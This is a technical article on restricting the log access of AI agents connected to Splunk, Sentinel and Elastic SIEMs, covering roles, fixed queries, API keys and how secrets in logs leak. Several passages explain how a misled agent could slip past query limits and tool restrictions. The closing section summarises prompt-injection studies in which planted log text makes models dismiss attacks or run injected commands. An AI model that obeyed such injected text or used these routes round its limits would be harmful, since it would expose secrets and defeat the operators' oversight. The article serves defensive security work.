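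In the earlier example of a SIEM that gains 100 secrets a day, an age limit of seven days would cut the number of secrets an agent can read in a year of logs from 36,500 to 700. But the newest secrets are the most likely to still work. R1 to R4 were logged within 14 minutes of each other, so an agent that starts investigating an alert the same morning can read all four under any practical age limit.

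Elastic has no equivalent setting. An administrator might try to add an age limit to the query inside a role, but Elastic doesn't allow `now` in date ranges there, so the role can't express "the last seven days". It can contain a fixed date:

```
"query": {
  "range": { "@timestamp": { "gte": "2026-12-01" } }
}
```

This role covers a week of data on 8 December and more than three months by March. A script could rewrite the date every night, but if it stopped, the role would cover one more day of data each day without any error. A fixed date works better in an API key that an administrator creates for one investigation and that expires when the investigation ends.

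By default, Elastic's agent tools skip the frozen tier, where many organisations keep their oldest logs, but the agent can include it by setting `include_frozen` to true. According to the parameter's description, the agent should do this only when the user or the agent's instructions call for frozen data, but a misled agent could ignore that.

Azure conditions can't set an age limit either, because they compare only text and Sentinel stores each record's time as a date. An administrator could have each record's date copied into a text column on arrival and list the permitted dates in the condition, but somebody would have to edit the list every day. The missing limit matters more in Sentinel's data lake than in most log stores because the lake can hold up to 12 years of records, according to Microsoft.

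### A list of safe commands

Splunk's MCP server rejects any query that uses a command outside its list of permitted SPL commands. The list is meant to block commands that could do damage, such as `delete`, which hides events from later searches. It does little to limit reading, because an agent can retrieve all four invented records with the basic `search` command alone.

The check also had a flaw that let commands nested inside another search bypass it. Splunk (2025) disclosed the flaw in December as CVE-2025-20381 and fixed it in version 0.2.4.

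Flaws like this are hard to rule out when a query is checked before it reaches the platform. The MCP server has to predict from the query's text what Splunk will do, and if the two interpret the text differently, a forbidden command can get through. Permissions inside the platform avoid this problem. Splunk checks whether a role may search an index when the search runs, so nesting the index's name deep in the query doesn't bypass the check.

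Since version 1.3, released in July 2026, the MCP server has accepted queries in SPL2, a newer version of Splunk's language, as well as in SPL. Radidiya writes that the same guardrails apply to both. A single SPL2 query can also search other Splunk installations through federated search, but the local field filters don't protect the remote data.

Administrators can add to the list of commands an agent may use, and should consider what each command can read as well as what it can change. For example, the `rest` command, which is on the list by default, can't create, change or delete anything. But according to Splunk's *MCP Server REST command support*, an agent can use it to query any of Splunk's internal interfaces, including those for users and roles. An attacker who misled the agent could use the command to find out which accounts are worth stealing.

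Administrators can switch off individual tools on the MCP server, such as `splunk_get_user_list`, which returns every user's roles and account status. But an agent that still has `splunk_run_query` can use `rest` to request much the same information. Radidiya describes the default commands as immutable, so an administrator probably can't remove `rest` from the list. Leaving the `list_all_users` capability out of the agent's role is more dependable, because Splunk itself checks that capability.

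### Limits on rows and requests

Version 2.0 of the MCP server lets administrators set a timeout for each tool call, a default number of rows, and a maximum number of calls per minute, but all three limit volume less than they appear to.

Splunk's *Connecting to the MCP Server and settings* defines the default row limit as the number of rows returned "when the caller does not specify a limit". The agent is the caller, so it can request more rows. The documentation for version 1.3 describes a firmer cap, under which `splunk_run_query` may fail if a search takes longer than a minute or returns more than 1,000 events.

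Splunk's *MCP Server rate limiting* explains that no rate limit applies until an administrator sets one. The server then counts calls in fixed one-minute windows and drops any above the limit until the next window starts. An agent limited to 10 calls a minute could therefore make 10 just before 09:01 and 10 more just after. Each server in a cluster also keeps its own count, so a cluster of three could accept 30 calls a minute if they were spread evenly.

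An agent can get round a one-day `srchTimeWin` by running 365 searches, one for each day of a year. At 10 calls a minute on one server, this would take about 37 minutes. With 1,000 events a call, the agent could still read 600,000 events an hour.

These limits would slow down someone trying to copy an entire index, and give the security team more time to notice. They are almost no use against someone looking for secrets, because secrets are short and easy to search for. One search for `access_token` would return R3 and up to 999 other events containing that label, and would stay well within every limit above.

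### Fixed queries with blanks to fill in

A more effective restriction is to stop the agent from writing queries. Free query tools, such as `splunk_run_query`, Sentinel's `query_lake` and Elastic's `execute_esql`, let the model write the entire query. In a parameterised tool, a person writes the query beforehand and the model supplies only the values of a few parameters, such as an address or a host name.

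All three platforms support this:

| | How the person marks a blank | Where the query comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Splunk | `$host$` | a saved search, or a custom tool |
| Sentinel (preview) | `{Address}` | a KQL query saved as a tool |
| Elastic | `?host` | a custom ES\|QL tool |

Elastic recommends tools with fixed queries mainly for correctness, because a fixed query enforces rules that a model might occasionally miss. Microsoft goes further, saying that custom tools give "granular control over the data accessible to your security agents".

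They can indeed do something that Sentinel's permissions can't, which is to hide a column. The following query could be a tool for investigating sign-ins from a suspicious address:

```
SigninLogs
| where TimeGenerated > ago(7d)
| where IPAddress == "{Address}"
| extend Account = iff(UserPrincipalName endswith "@example.com",
                       UserPrincipalName, "HIDDEN")
| project TimeGenerated, ResultType, Location, Account
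| top 100 by TimeGenerated
```

The first two `where` lines select rows from the last seven days that match the address the agent supplies. The `extend` line adds an `Account` column, which contains the user name if it ends in the company's domain and "HIDDEN" if it doesn't. The `project` line keeps only the four columns it names, and the last line keeps the 100 newest rows.

If R2 and R4 were in this table and the agent supplied 203.0.113.24, it would see this (with the result codes put into words):

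| Time | Result | Location | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:04:05 | success | Leeds, UK | mkeller@example.com |
| 09:03:41 | failure | Leeds, UK | HIDDEN |

The agent can see that a sign-in failed and that Maria Keller signed in from the same address 24 seconds later, which looks like a typing mistake, but it can't see the password. The earlier record filter on user names had to remove all of R2 to protect the same password. This query also has a rolling seven-day limit, which an Azure condition can't provide.

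An attacker's guesses at account names would also appear as "HIDDEN" unless they ended in `@example.com`. The agent could still count them, which is often enough to recognise an attack, but a person would have to look up the names.

The administrator should check that a parameter can't change the rest of the query. If the platform pastes the agent's value into the query text, a value containing a quotation mark or a vertical bar might end the condition early and add a command. Microsoft's instructions for creating the tools don't cover how Sentinel inserts values, so the administrator needs to test this. Elastic lets the tool's author give each parameter a type, such as date or integer, which at least narrows what the agent can supply.

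Radidiya notes that an agent can override the time range of a Splunk saved search when running it, so a seven-day range in the search doesn't restrict the agent to seven days. A seven-day `srchTimeEarliest` in the agent's role would still apply.

Fixed queries are most limiting when an investigation takes an unexpected turn. In the jsmith case, an agent with tools only for sign-ins could not have looked up what Word did on the workstation. Adding a tool for every possible question doesn't work well either. Elastic advises giving each agent a limited number of relevant tools, because more tools are not always better. Fixed queries suit routine alerts that analysts already handle with a checklist, and the agent can pass anything else to a person.

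### Other ways to reach the same table

The query above hides columns only in its own results. As with a saved KQL function, the agent's identity still needs permission to read the whole table, so an unrestricted query would return the hidden columns.

An administrator therefore has to find every other way the agent could query the table. Splunk makes this easiest. Since version 1.3, administrators can map roles to tools, and users can see and call only the tools mapped to at least one of their roles. An administrator could allow an agent's role to use `splunk_run_saved_search` but not `splunk_run_query`. The mapping is optional, so the administrator has to set it up. The administrator should also check which saved searches the agent can open, since a colleague's search may return every field.

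The account behind the agent can still search Splunk directly, but the agent might not have credentials that let it do so. Splunk's MCP server issues encrypted tokens that don't work for direct calls to Splunk, so someone who stole one could use only the mapped tools, while someone who stole the user's password could search Splunk directly.

Sentinel requires at least the Security Reader role to run custom tools, and that role also permits free-form queries through `query_lake`. But `query_lake` is in a separate tool collection with its own web address, so an administrator can connect the agent's application to only the collection of custom tools. Injected text in a log record can still mislead the model, but it can't make the application call a tool outside that collection.

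That protection works in an application where the administrator controls the list of connections and the agent has no other way to reach the network. It is much weaker in a coding assistant on an analyst's laptop, where the agent may be able to run commands or add a connection itself. It also doesn't stop someone with stolen credentials from connecting to `query_lake` through another application.

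Agents' tools are harder to limit in Elastic. An administrator can build an agent with a single ES|QL tool that returns four columns, and remove `execute_esql` from its list, but the agent will still have the built-in tools, mentioned earlier, that administrators can't remove. Elastic calls them HTTP API tools, and the agent can use them to call Elasticsearch and Kibana, Elastic's web interface. Elastic leaves them off the page where administrators review tools, so the agent can look more restricted than it is.

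The tool that makes the calls, `execute_api`, prompts the user to confirm operations that can change or delete existing data, but not ordinary reads. According to Elastic, the calls can use every privilege of the user or API key, including those unrelated to agents. A misled agent could therefore bypass the four-column tool and request the whole document without triggering a confirmation prompt.

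By default, the tool that lists operations is off, so an agent can call only those whose identifiers it already knows. This limits the agent only slightly, because the identifiers follow a simple pattern, such as `indices.get_mapping`, and a capable model may know or guess the common ones. An attacker could also include an identifier in the injected text.

Administrators can require confirmation before an agent uses a custom tool, but Elastic skips that step when a program calls the tool through the Tools API or Elastic's MCP server. Elastic's *Run a tool* lists the privilege to read Agent Builder as the only requirement for running a tool through the Tools API. Anyone whose API key lets them chat with an agent could therefore also run `execute_esql` directly, on any index the key can read.

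In Elastic, then, a custom tool is convenient for the agent but is not a security boundary. If the agent must not read a field, the administrator should use field-level security or give the agent a separate index without that field. The administrator can also run the agent outside Elastic, with no Elastic credentials, and put a small program between them. The program holds the API key, runs the fixed query and passes the four columns to the agent.

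### Testing query limits on the four records

This test assumes that the agent's identity can read all three stores and, except in the third row, that the agent is working on the morning of the events:

| Limit | What the agent can read | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|
| one-day `srchTimeWin` | R1, R2, R3, R4 | 3 |
| seven-day `srchTimeEarliest` | R1, R2, R3, R4 | 3 |
| seven-day `srchTimeEarliest`, eight days later | none | 0 |
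| safe commands only | R1, R2, R3, R4 | 3 |
| 10 calls a minute, 1,000 events a call | R1, R2, R3, R4 | 3 |
| the fixed sign-in query, with no other tool | four columns of R2 and R4 | 0 |
| the fixed sign-in query and a free query tool | R1, R2, R3, R4 | 3 |

The fixed sign-in query can't help with an alert about `svc_backup` connecting to FS-03, because the evidence is in R1. The command line in R1 contains both the account name that the agent needs and the password that it doesn't. A fixed query can separate them. In ES|QL, run by a program like the one described above:

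```
FROM logs-process-*
| WHERE time > NOW() - 7 days
| GROK command_line "/user:%{NOTSPACE:account}"
| WHERE account == ?account
| KEEP time, host, user, program, account
| LIMIT 100
```

The `GROK` line copies the text after `/user:`, up to the next space, into a new column called `account`. The next line compares that column with the name the agent supplied, and `KEEP` leaves out the command line. For `svc_backup`, the query shows that dpatel ran `net.exe` on FS-02 at 08:52 with that account. Hiding the `command_line` field would have removed the link between dpatel and `svc_backup`. The query finds only commands that use the `/user:` format, so the team would need other patterns for other programs.

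A parameter is safer when the query compares it with a complete value that isn't secret, such as an account name, a host or an address. Letting the agent search the hidden command line for any text would be simpler, but an attacker could then have it guess the password one character at a time by testing `Copper-L`, then `Copper-La`, and so on, as with partial terms in Elasticsearch.

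## Whose permissions the agent uses and how grants combine

Index lists, filters, field permissions and time limits all belong to an identity, so they restrict the agent only if it signs in as one that has them. The agent can use the account of the person asking, which is called delegated access, or its own account. Either account may have several roles, and on all three platforms a second role usually adds access.

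### Using the analyst's account

Splunk's MCP server delegates an analyst's access to the agent, which "sees exactly what that analyst sees", as Radidiya puts it, so administrators maintain only one set of permissions. The analyst signs in through a browser with OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a person without learning their password.

Delegation also makes access easier to remove. When an administrator revokes an analyst's access to Splunk, the analyst's agent loses access too, and nobody has to find and remove a long-lived token in a configuration file. Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection*, however, warns that removing someone from the identity provider, the service that handles staff sign-ins, leaves that person's agent connections in place until somebody revokes them manually.

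The audit trail improves as well, because each search is tied to a named person. Splunk also labels searches from the MCP server in its `_audit` index. Without that label, a reviewer could not tell whether the analyst had typed a suspicious search or the agent had run it after reading an injected instruction.

The main objection to letting an agent inherit a senior analyst's permissions is that they are broad. The organisation chose them for a person, who can be trusted not to search every index just because a log record contains an instruction to do so.

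Delegation can also make results depend on who asks. If a senior and a junior analyst give the agent the same alert, it might find the process record that explains the alert only when it runs with the senior analyst's permissions. If an alert starts the agent automatically, there is no person whose permissions it could use.

### Giving the agent its own account

Giving the agent its own account solves both problems. The administrator can assign it a narrow role, and its access stays the same no matter who asks or when an alert arrives. But everyone who can question the agent can then use its access.

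Suppose a senior analyst can read all three stores that hold R1 to R4, a junior analyst can read only the sign-in logs, and the agent's own account can read the sign-in and application logs. The number of secrets exposed through the agent depends on the arrangement:

| Who asks | Delegated access | Agent's own account | Only what both may read |
|---|---|---|---|
| senior analyst | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| junior analyst | 1 | 2 | 1 |

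If the junior analyst asks about failed orders, an agent using its own account can show them R3, including a live token they could not have retrieved directly. This makes the agent a confused deputy, even without an attacker or injected text.

The safest option is to let the agent read only what both its own permissions and those of the person asking allow. The agent can then never read more than that person, and a senior analyst's agent can't read everything the analyst can. Of the three platforms, Elastic comes closest to this with its API keys.

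In Splunk, an administrator can get a similar result by giving each analyst a second account, such as `dpatel-agent`, with a narrower role. The analyst signs in with that account when connecting the agent, so the audit trail still identifies a person. This doubles the number of accounts, and the administrator has to remember to disable both when the analyst leaves. For an unattended agent, a separate account with a narrow role is the natural choice, provided that few people can ask the agent questions.

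### How Splunk combines roles

Splunk roles are additive grants, meaning that a user's rights are the sum of all their roles, so adding a narrow role never removes a right. Suppose an administrator writes these two roles:

```
[role_signin_agent]
srchIndexesAllowed = signin
srchTimeEarliest = 604800

[role_threat_hunter]
srchIndexesAllowed = signin;process;orders_app
srchTimeEarliest = 7776000
fieldFilterExemption = mask_command_line
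```

The first role is for the agent. The second is for experienced analysts, who can search three indexes, look back 90 days and see command lines that a field filter hides from everyone else. An analyst who already has the second role connects an agent, and the administrator adds the first role to the analyst's account to restrict it. The result on the morning of the four records is:

| | `signin_agent` only | `threat_hunter` only | Both |
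|---|---|---|---|
| Indexes | `signin` | all three | all three |
| Oldest event | 7 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Field filter on command lines | applies | doesn't apply | doesn't apply |
| Secrets exposed | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Adding the narrow role did not restrict the agent, because its account still had the broad role. To restrict the agent, the administrator has to connect it through an account without the broad role. When somebody needs the capabilities of a broad role but fewer indexes, Splunk recommends creating a new role with exactly those capabilities and indexes.

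Two roles together can even allow something that neither allows alone. Suppose one role lets a user read the last 90 days of `signin` and another lets them read the last seven days of `process`. Splunk applies the less restrictive time limit to everything the user can read, so a user with both roles can read `process` records from up to 90 days ago. An administrator who checked each role separately would not notice this.

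Administrators also can't remove field-filter exemptions from a role that inherits them. Splunk's *Roles and permissions* advises administrators to consider inheritance before they exempt a role. This matters most for an agent whose role imports an analyst's role just to get the right to run searches.

### When search filters widen access

Search filters are an exception to the additive rule. If one of a user's roles has a filter and the others have none, the filter still applies. Splunk gives the example of its predefined `power` and `user` roles, which have no filters. Someone who holds both and then receives a third role with a filter can see only what that filter allows.

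Once two roles have filters, the result depends on a setting called `srchFilterSelecting`. When it is true, which is the default, Splunk joins the filters with OR, so an event has to pass only one of them. When it is false, Splunk joins them with AND, so an event has to pass all of them. Neither value suits every filter:

| Filters in the two roles | Joined with OR | Joined with AND |
|---|---|---|
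| `host::FS-02` and `host::FS-03` | events from both servers | nothing |
| `NOT host::HR-01` and `NOT host::PAY-01` | everything | everything except those two servers |

An event has only one host, so it can't come from both file servers, and AND hides everything in the top row. In the bottom row, an event from HR-01 fails the first filter but passes the second, because it didn't come from PAY-01. OR shows any event that passes at least one filter, so the combined filters hide neither sensitive server, although each filter would hide one on its own.

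In *BEWARE*, a post on Splunk's forum, the_wolverine reported that combining the filters `NOT abc` and `NOT xyz` let users see practically everything, since only events containing both terms were excluded. In reply, martin_mueller suggested setting `srchFilterSelecting` to false, which is the right choice for filters that exclude events. Filters that list permitted events usually need the default.

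An administrator can use both values at once. Splunk joins the filters from roles set to true with OR, joins those from roles set to false with AND, and requires an event to pass both groups. Splunk illustrates this with three roles:

```
((sourcetype!=ex1) OR (sourcetype!=ex3 AND index=main))
AND (sourcetype=ex2)
```

Only the last line of the result has any effect. An event whose source type is `ex2` can't have the source type `ex1`, so it always passes the first line. Few administrators would spot that by reading three separate roles, which is a good reason to give an agent one role with one filter.

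Splunk's introduction to roles makes mistakes more likely because it says that Splunk "applies the restrictions of each search filter", which sounds as if filters are combined with AND. The reference page for role settings gives OR as the default. An administrator can check how the filters combine by signing in with the agent's account and, for each filter, searching for an event it should hide. The `admin` role needs particular care because its filter is `*`, which matches everything and overrides the filters of any roles it imports.

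### Azure: a broad role cancels a condition

Azure also adds up role assignments. Suppose an administrator gives the agent's identity a role with a condition that allows only the `SigninLogs` table. The identity also belongs to a group of monitoring tools, and a colleague has given that group a role on the same workspace with the `*/read` permission, which allows reading everything. The agent can then read every table, because the second assignment has no condition.

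Microsoft describes this outcome and says that a condition takes effect only if the administrator removes any assignment with broader access. Azure roles have no explicit deny action, so the administrator can't fix the problem by adding a third role that blocks access to the process logs.

The broader assignment is easy to miss because it may have been made to a group before the agent existed, but a test query on a forbidden table will reveal it.

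### Why Sentinel's agent tools open the whole data lake

In the Azure example, an administrator could restore the limit by removing a role. Sentinel's data lake is harder to restrict, because Microsoft requires a broad role for the tools that agents use to search it. The problem develops in four steps:

1. An administrator connects an agent to the data exploration tools on Sentinel's MCP server. Microsoft requires the account to have at least one of three Entra ID roles: Security Reader, Security Operator or Security Administrator.
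2. The administrator chooses Security Reader, the least powerful of the three. According to Microsoft, the role can read every workspace in the data lake.
3. To narrow this, the administrator gives the account a second role with a Sentinel scope, such as "Spain". The scope has no effect, because Microsoft treats scopes as additive and the broad Entra role still applies.
4. The administrator then tries to attach the scope to Security Reader itself. This isn't possible, because Sentinel scopes work only with roles in Unified RBAC.

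An agent admitted in this way can read R1 to R4 and every other record in the lake, including those of a subsidiary with its own workspace. `query_lake` accepts a workspace identifier that limits a query to one workspace, but the agent chooses the identifier, and another tool lists every workspace the account can reach.

Giving the agent a separate account changes the name in the audit log but not what the agent can read. Microsoft lets programs use the tools through service principals or managed identities, which are accounts whose credentials Azure manages, but these need one of the same three roles. Microsoft also lists Security Reader as a requirement for its automated workflow connector, which can run as a signed-in user or as a program.

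With delegated access, requiring Security Reader may widen what a person can read. A junior analyst who could previously see one workspace needs the role to use the agent, and can then read the whole lake even without the agent. The role also gives access outside Sentinel, and Microsoft warns that global Entra roles often give a security team more access across its portals than the organisation would want.

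Microsoft documents narrower ways to read the lake. An Azure role such as Microsoft Sentinel Reader can cover a single workspace, and a scoped Unified RBAC role can limit access to tagged records. But neither is on the list of roles for the MCP tools, which was unchanged in June 2026. Microsoft also describes Unified RBAC as restricting access to the Defender portal, so an agent connecting from outside the portal may not be able to use a Unified RBAC role.

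The list could be stricter than the server. An administrator can check by giving a test account only an Azure role on one workspace and using that account to ask the MCP server for the available workspaces. If the server lists just that one, the administrator can try a query before giving the agent the same role. If the server refuses the account, it is safer to leave the data exploration tools disconnected. A small program can instead query the workspace through Log Analytics, using an identity with an Azure condition, and pass the results to the agent.

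If the scoped route does work, the administrator should check whether the role will also cover new data. Microsoft says Unified RBAC assignments can automatically include data sources and workspaces that the organisation adds later. This is convenient for a senior analyst, but it could give an agent access to a new payroll workspace without anyone deciding to grant it.

### How two safe Elastic roles expose a password

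Elastic adds up its roles too, and the result can be worse than the sum of what each role shows. These two roles both cover the sign-in logs:

```
Role A, for counting sign-ins
"names": ["logs-signin-*"],
"privileges": ["read"],
"field_security": {
  "grant": ["time", "result", "address", "location", "device"]
}

Role B, for looking up staff
"names": ["logs-signin-*"],
"privileges": ["read"],
"query": {
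  "wildcard": { "user_name": "*@example.com" }
}
```

Role A shows every sign-in but hides the account. Role B shows every field, but only when the user name ends in the company's domain. Neither exposes the password that somebody typed into the user-name box in R2. An administrator might reasonably give both to an agent, expecting it to see R4 in full and R2 without the user name. This is what it can actually read:

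| Roles | R2 | R4 | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | five fields, without the user name | five fields | 0 |
| B | hidden | every field | 0 |
| A and B | every field, including the password | every field | 1 |

The password appears because Elasticsearch combines the document rules and the field rules separately. A document has to satisfy only one role's query, and Role A has no query, so every document is visible. A field has to be visible in only one role, and Role B has no field list, so every field is visible. Elasticsearch then applies both results without tracking which role allowed which part. Elastic warns about a similar pair of roles.

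Exceptions to field permissions can disappear in the same way. In another of Elastic's examples, one role grants all fields that begin with `a.` except those that begin with `a.b`. A second role grants the `a.b` fields except those that begin with `a.b.c`. A user with both roles can read all the `a.` fields except those that begin with `a.b.c`, so the user can read most of what the first role excluded.

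An administrator can put both rules in a single role. The agent would then see R4 without the user name and would not see R2, which is safe but less useful than the administrator wanted. To show R4 in full and R2 in part, the organisation needs two indexes.

### Elastic: giving the agent part of a person's access

An API key works the other way round, because its list of permissions can only subtract from its owner's. Elastic's *Create an API key* describes the result as an intersection, which means that the key can read only what both its own list and the owner's permissions allow:

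```
what the key can read = (owner's role 1 + owner's role 2 + ...) ∩ key's list
```

Suppose an analyst can read the sign-in, process and application logs, and creates a key that lists the sign-in and payroll logs. The key gives access only to the sign-in logs, because the process and application logs aren't on its list and the analyst can't read the payroll logs.

The intersection also prevents the unintended access that the two roles create together. An analyst who holds both Role A and Role B can read the password in R2, but a key that grants only the five fields in Role A can't. The administrator should put the restrictions in a single entry, though, because several entries in one key presumably add up as roles do.

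A team can therefore write one narrow list of what the agent may read and have each analyst create a key from it. A senior analyst's agent then gets only what is on the list, and a junior's agent gets only the items on it that the junior may also read. This arrangement corresponds to the safest column in the earlier table. It works for an agent that connects from outside with a key, but not in Elastic's own chat window, where the agent has all of the analyst's permissions.

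Nobody can use one Elasticsearch API key to create another that has any privileges, so an attacker who misleads an agent that connects with a key can't have it make a second key for later use. An agent in the chat window may lack that protection, because it can call Elasticsearch with its user's privileges, and many users are allowed to create keys.

### Old permissions in API keys

For the owner's side of the intersection, Elasticsearch uses a snapshot of the owner's permissions taken when the owner creates the key. Later changes to the owner's roles don't affect the snapshot. Roger reported an example on Elastic's forum, in *APIKey retains the cluster privileges at the time is was created*. After Roger corrected a user's role, a search worked with the user's password and with a new key, but returned nothing with the user's existing key.

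A snapshot that holds too many permissions is more dangerous than one that holds too few, as Roger's did. If a senior analyst creates a key for an agent in March and moves to a job without access to the process logs in June, the agent can still read those logs in December, and someone checking the analyst's roles would not see that access.

An expiry date limits how long this can last. Elastic recommends 30 to 90 days for production keys and one to seven days for development keys, but the default depends on where the key is created. A key from the quick menu in Elastic's web interface lasts 90 days, while Elastic says a key from the full API key page never expires unless its creator sets a date. The full page is also where a user can restrict what the key may read, so an administrator who carefully limits a key's access could still create one that never expires.

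Elastic points out that everyone who uses a shared key acts with the same permissions, which recreates the confused deputy problem that arises when an agent uses its own account. The log would show only that a query ran under a key such as `agent-key-3`, not who had authorised the program using it.

### OAuth connections and service accounts

OAuth solves the problems of stale permissions and missing names. Each person authorises their own connection, which uses that person's current permissions. According to Elastic's *OAuth for MCP clients*, a change to a custom role applies immediately, and other changes apply when the connection next renews its token. Its short-lived tokens work only with the MCP server, not for direct calls to Elasticsearch. OAuth is available only on Elastic Serverless, where Elastic manages the servers.

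Elastic's *Your AI agent doesn't need your API key* argues for OAuth partly because a stolen key opens everything its creator can access. That is true of a key without a list of permissions, but a key with a narrow list opens much less. OAuth makes a stolen credential less useful, but an agent connected through it can still read everything its user can, so a misled agent is no less dangerous. Elastic acknowledges this by suggesting that anyone who wants an agent with less access than their own should authorise the connection from a more limited account or keep using a restricted key.

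Elastic also offers user-managed service accounts for agents that work without a person. These accounts are identities for programs. An administrator assigns their roles, and nobody can use them to sign in to the web interface. Elastic says an agent running as a service account can read only the indices that the account's role allows.

| How the agent connects | What it can read | If the person later loses access |
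|---|---|---|
| API key without a list | everything its owner could read at creation | the key keeps the old access |
| API key with a list | the part of the list that its owner could read at creation | the key keeps the old access |
| OAuth | everything the person can read now | the agent loses it too |
| Service account | whatever the account's role allows | no effect |

A service account doesn't depend on one employee's permissions, so it suits an agent that starts whenever an alert arrives. However, its credentials may last a long time. Elastic has said that tokens for its built-in service accounts never expire, and an administrator should assume the same of tokens for user-managed service accounts until a test shows otherwise.

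A service account with a narrow role could still see records that a more privileged person retrieved. Conversations with Elastic's agents are private by default, but their owners can make them public or share them with named colleagues, who can read the full history. To read a shared conversation, a colleague needs access to the agent and to the workspace area it belongs to, but Elastic doesn't list access to the underlying indices as a requirement. If a senior analyst's agent finds R1 and the analyst makes the conversation public, a junior colleague or a service account that can read only the sign-in logs could probably read the password of `svc_backup` there.

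## How reading a secret can lead to disclosure or misuse

If a junior colleague reads the password of `svc_backup` in a shared conversation, they can sign in as the backup account. Nobody gave them that access, and the agent that found the password could only read logs. A right to read can therefore become a right to do whatever a secret allows, provided that four things are true:

1. The agent's read scope contains a secret that still works.
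2. The agent retrieves it.
3. Someone who shouldn't have the secret can influence the agent or see its output.
4. The secret has a route out, or the agent has a tool that accepts it.

An administrator can prevent the harm by making any one of these four conditions false, so each is worth testing separately. The conditions resemble Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* describes as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The four conditions also cover accidents in which a colleague sees a secret with no attacker involved, and cases in which the agent uses the secret without sending it anywhere.

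### Secrets that still work

Logs almost certainly contain working secrets. Splunk's MCP server wrote its users' session tokens to `_internal` (CVE-2026-20205), and Mitiga found hundreds of probable passwords in sign-in logs.

Because tokens expire, someone who finds R3 in an old support ticket months later will probably be unable to use its token. Expiry helps much less against an agent, which usually starts soon after an alert, when the newest tokens are still valid. Passwords and API keys often have no expiry date, and GitGuardian found that most of the valid secrets from 2022 still worked four years later.

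The four invented records differ in what they would give an attacker:

| Record | What the attacker gains | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | the files in the backup folder on FS-03 | a connection to the internal network |
| R2 | Maria Keller's account | her user name, which is in R4, and her second factor if the company requires one |
| R3 | whatever the token allows in the orders service | a connection to the service before the token expires |
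| R4 | a name, an email address and a city, useful for a phishing message | nothing |

R3 is probably the most urgent. A service that accepts a token normally doesn't require a password or a second factor, so if the orders service is open to the internet, the attacker can use the token from anywhere.

### What intruders look for in logs

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists log enumeration as technique T1654. According to its entry, intruders search logs for sign-in records, vulnerable software and other machines on the network. Some watch the logs live to see how the defenders are responding, and some export logs in bulk to study elsewhere. The entry also lists SIEMs as possible targets.

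Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state, used PowerShell to extract records of successful logons from Windows security logs, according to a February 2024 joint advisory from US and allied agencies. The group was looking for accounts and how they were used, so it would have valued R4 even though R4 contains no secret.

Other intruders have used secrets from recorded web traffic. In autumn 2023, someone broke into the customer support system of Okta, the sign-in service, and downloaded files belonging to 134 customers. Some were recordings of browser traffic that customers had attached to support requests, and the recordings contained session tokens. Okta reported that the intruder used the tokens to take over the sessions of five customers. No agent was involved, but the case shows that an intruder who can only read files may gain access to other companies.

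### How a secret reaches the agent

A secret that an agent can read does no harm until a query returns it. How often that happens by accident depends on where the secrets are. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes a simulated company whose detection system sent a language model about 85 alerts a day, each with up to 25 events, or at most about 2,125 events a day. At that volume, if one record in a million contained a secret and the events were a random sample, the model would receive a secret about once every 15 months.

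But an investigation concentrates on failed sign-ins and command lines, where R1 and R2 are, rather than sampling at random. If one such record in a thousand contained a secret, the same model would read about two secrets a day. Shortening the records doesn't help much either. Canale cut each event's free text to 400 characters, but the whole command in R1, including the password, is only 57 characters long.

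A misled agent depends far less on chance to find a secret. One search for `access_token` returns R3 if the token is in the read scope. R1 is harder to find by searching because nothing labels its password, but a language model that reads a few thousand process records can recognise `Copper-Lantern-58` as a password from its position in the command.

### How outsiders' text reaches the agent

Someone can see a secret in the agent's output without influencing the agent, for example when the agent's account can read more than theirs can. Influencing the agent is also easier than it may seem, because outsiders write part of what a SIEM stores. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists fields that an attacker can fill in without an account: the browser's user-agent string, the URL, the request body, the DNS query name and the attempted username. Even a failed attack can leave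 text in the logs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, Cloudflare's firewall records some blocked requests word for word.

Researchers have tested two things an attacker might want from this: a wrong judgement about an alert, and a harmful action.

To test whether injected text could distort a model's judgements, Pandey and Bhujang added four kinds of it to invented attack logs. They then asked gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to classify each log, summarise it or recommend a response. Each combination of text, task and defence covered 120 malicious logs. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model classify an attack as harmless. False claims of authority did so 68% of the time when the model had no defences, and 15% when the researchers marked every field as untrusted data. The model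 was most vulnerable when summarising. Text that imitated the end of a log entry and then gave a harmless verdict corrupted 96% of undefended summaries, usually by making the model omit or play down the attack. Across all conditions, the strongest defence cut the injections' average success rate from 27% to 12%.

Newer models do better but still make mistakes. Canale tested Gemini 4, one of the strongest models now available, on simulated alerts. Fixed injected phrases never caused it to dismiss an attack. Canale then had a second model write the injected text and try again after seeing the verdict. This attacker got Gemini 4 to dismiss 17% of 24 attacks on the first attempt and no more in the next three. It got Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a cheaper model, to dismiss 56% of 27 attacks within eight attempts. The successful texts were cover stories, such as an invented maintenance ticket. They contained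 no instructions, so telling a model to treat log fields as data does little against them.

Canale's attacker could see the agent's verdict, an advantage a real outsider would rarely have. Even so, most of its attempts backfired because the model called the activity malicious.

For an agent that has tools, the more important question is whether log text can make it do something. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, gave eight models a set of realistic cloud logs containing 32 planted commands, and ran each case five times. The test system intercepted the commands, so nothing was harmed. Shah counted how often a model's first dangerous command was exactly the planted one:

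| Model | Allowed to fix problems | Told only to investigate and report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

All eight models are older than today's leading ones. The right-hand column more closely matches an investigation agent, and its results are fairly reassuring, but they depend on the model obeying an instruction that the SIEM can't enforce.

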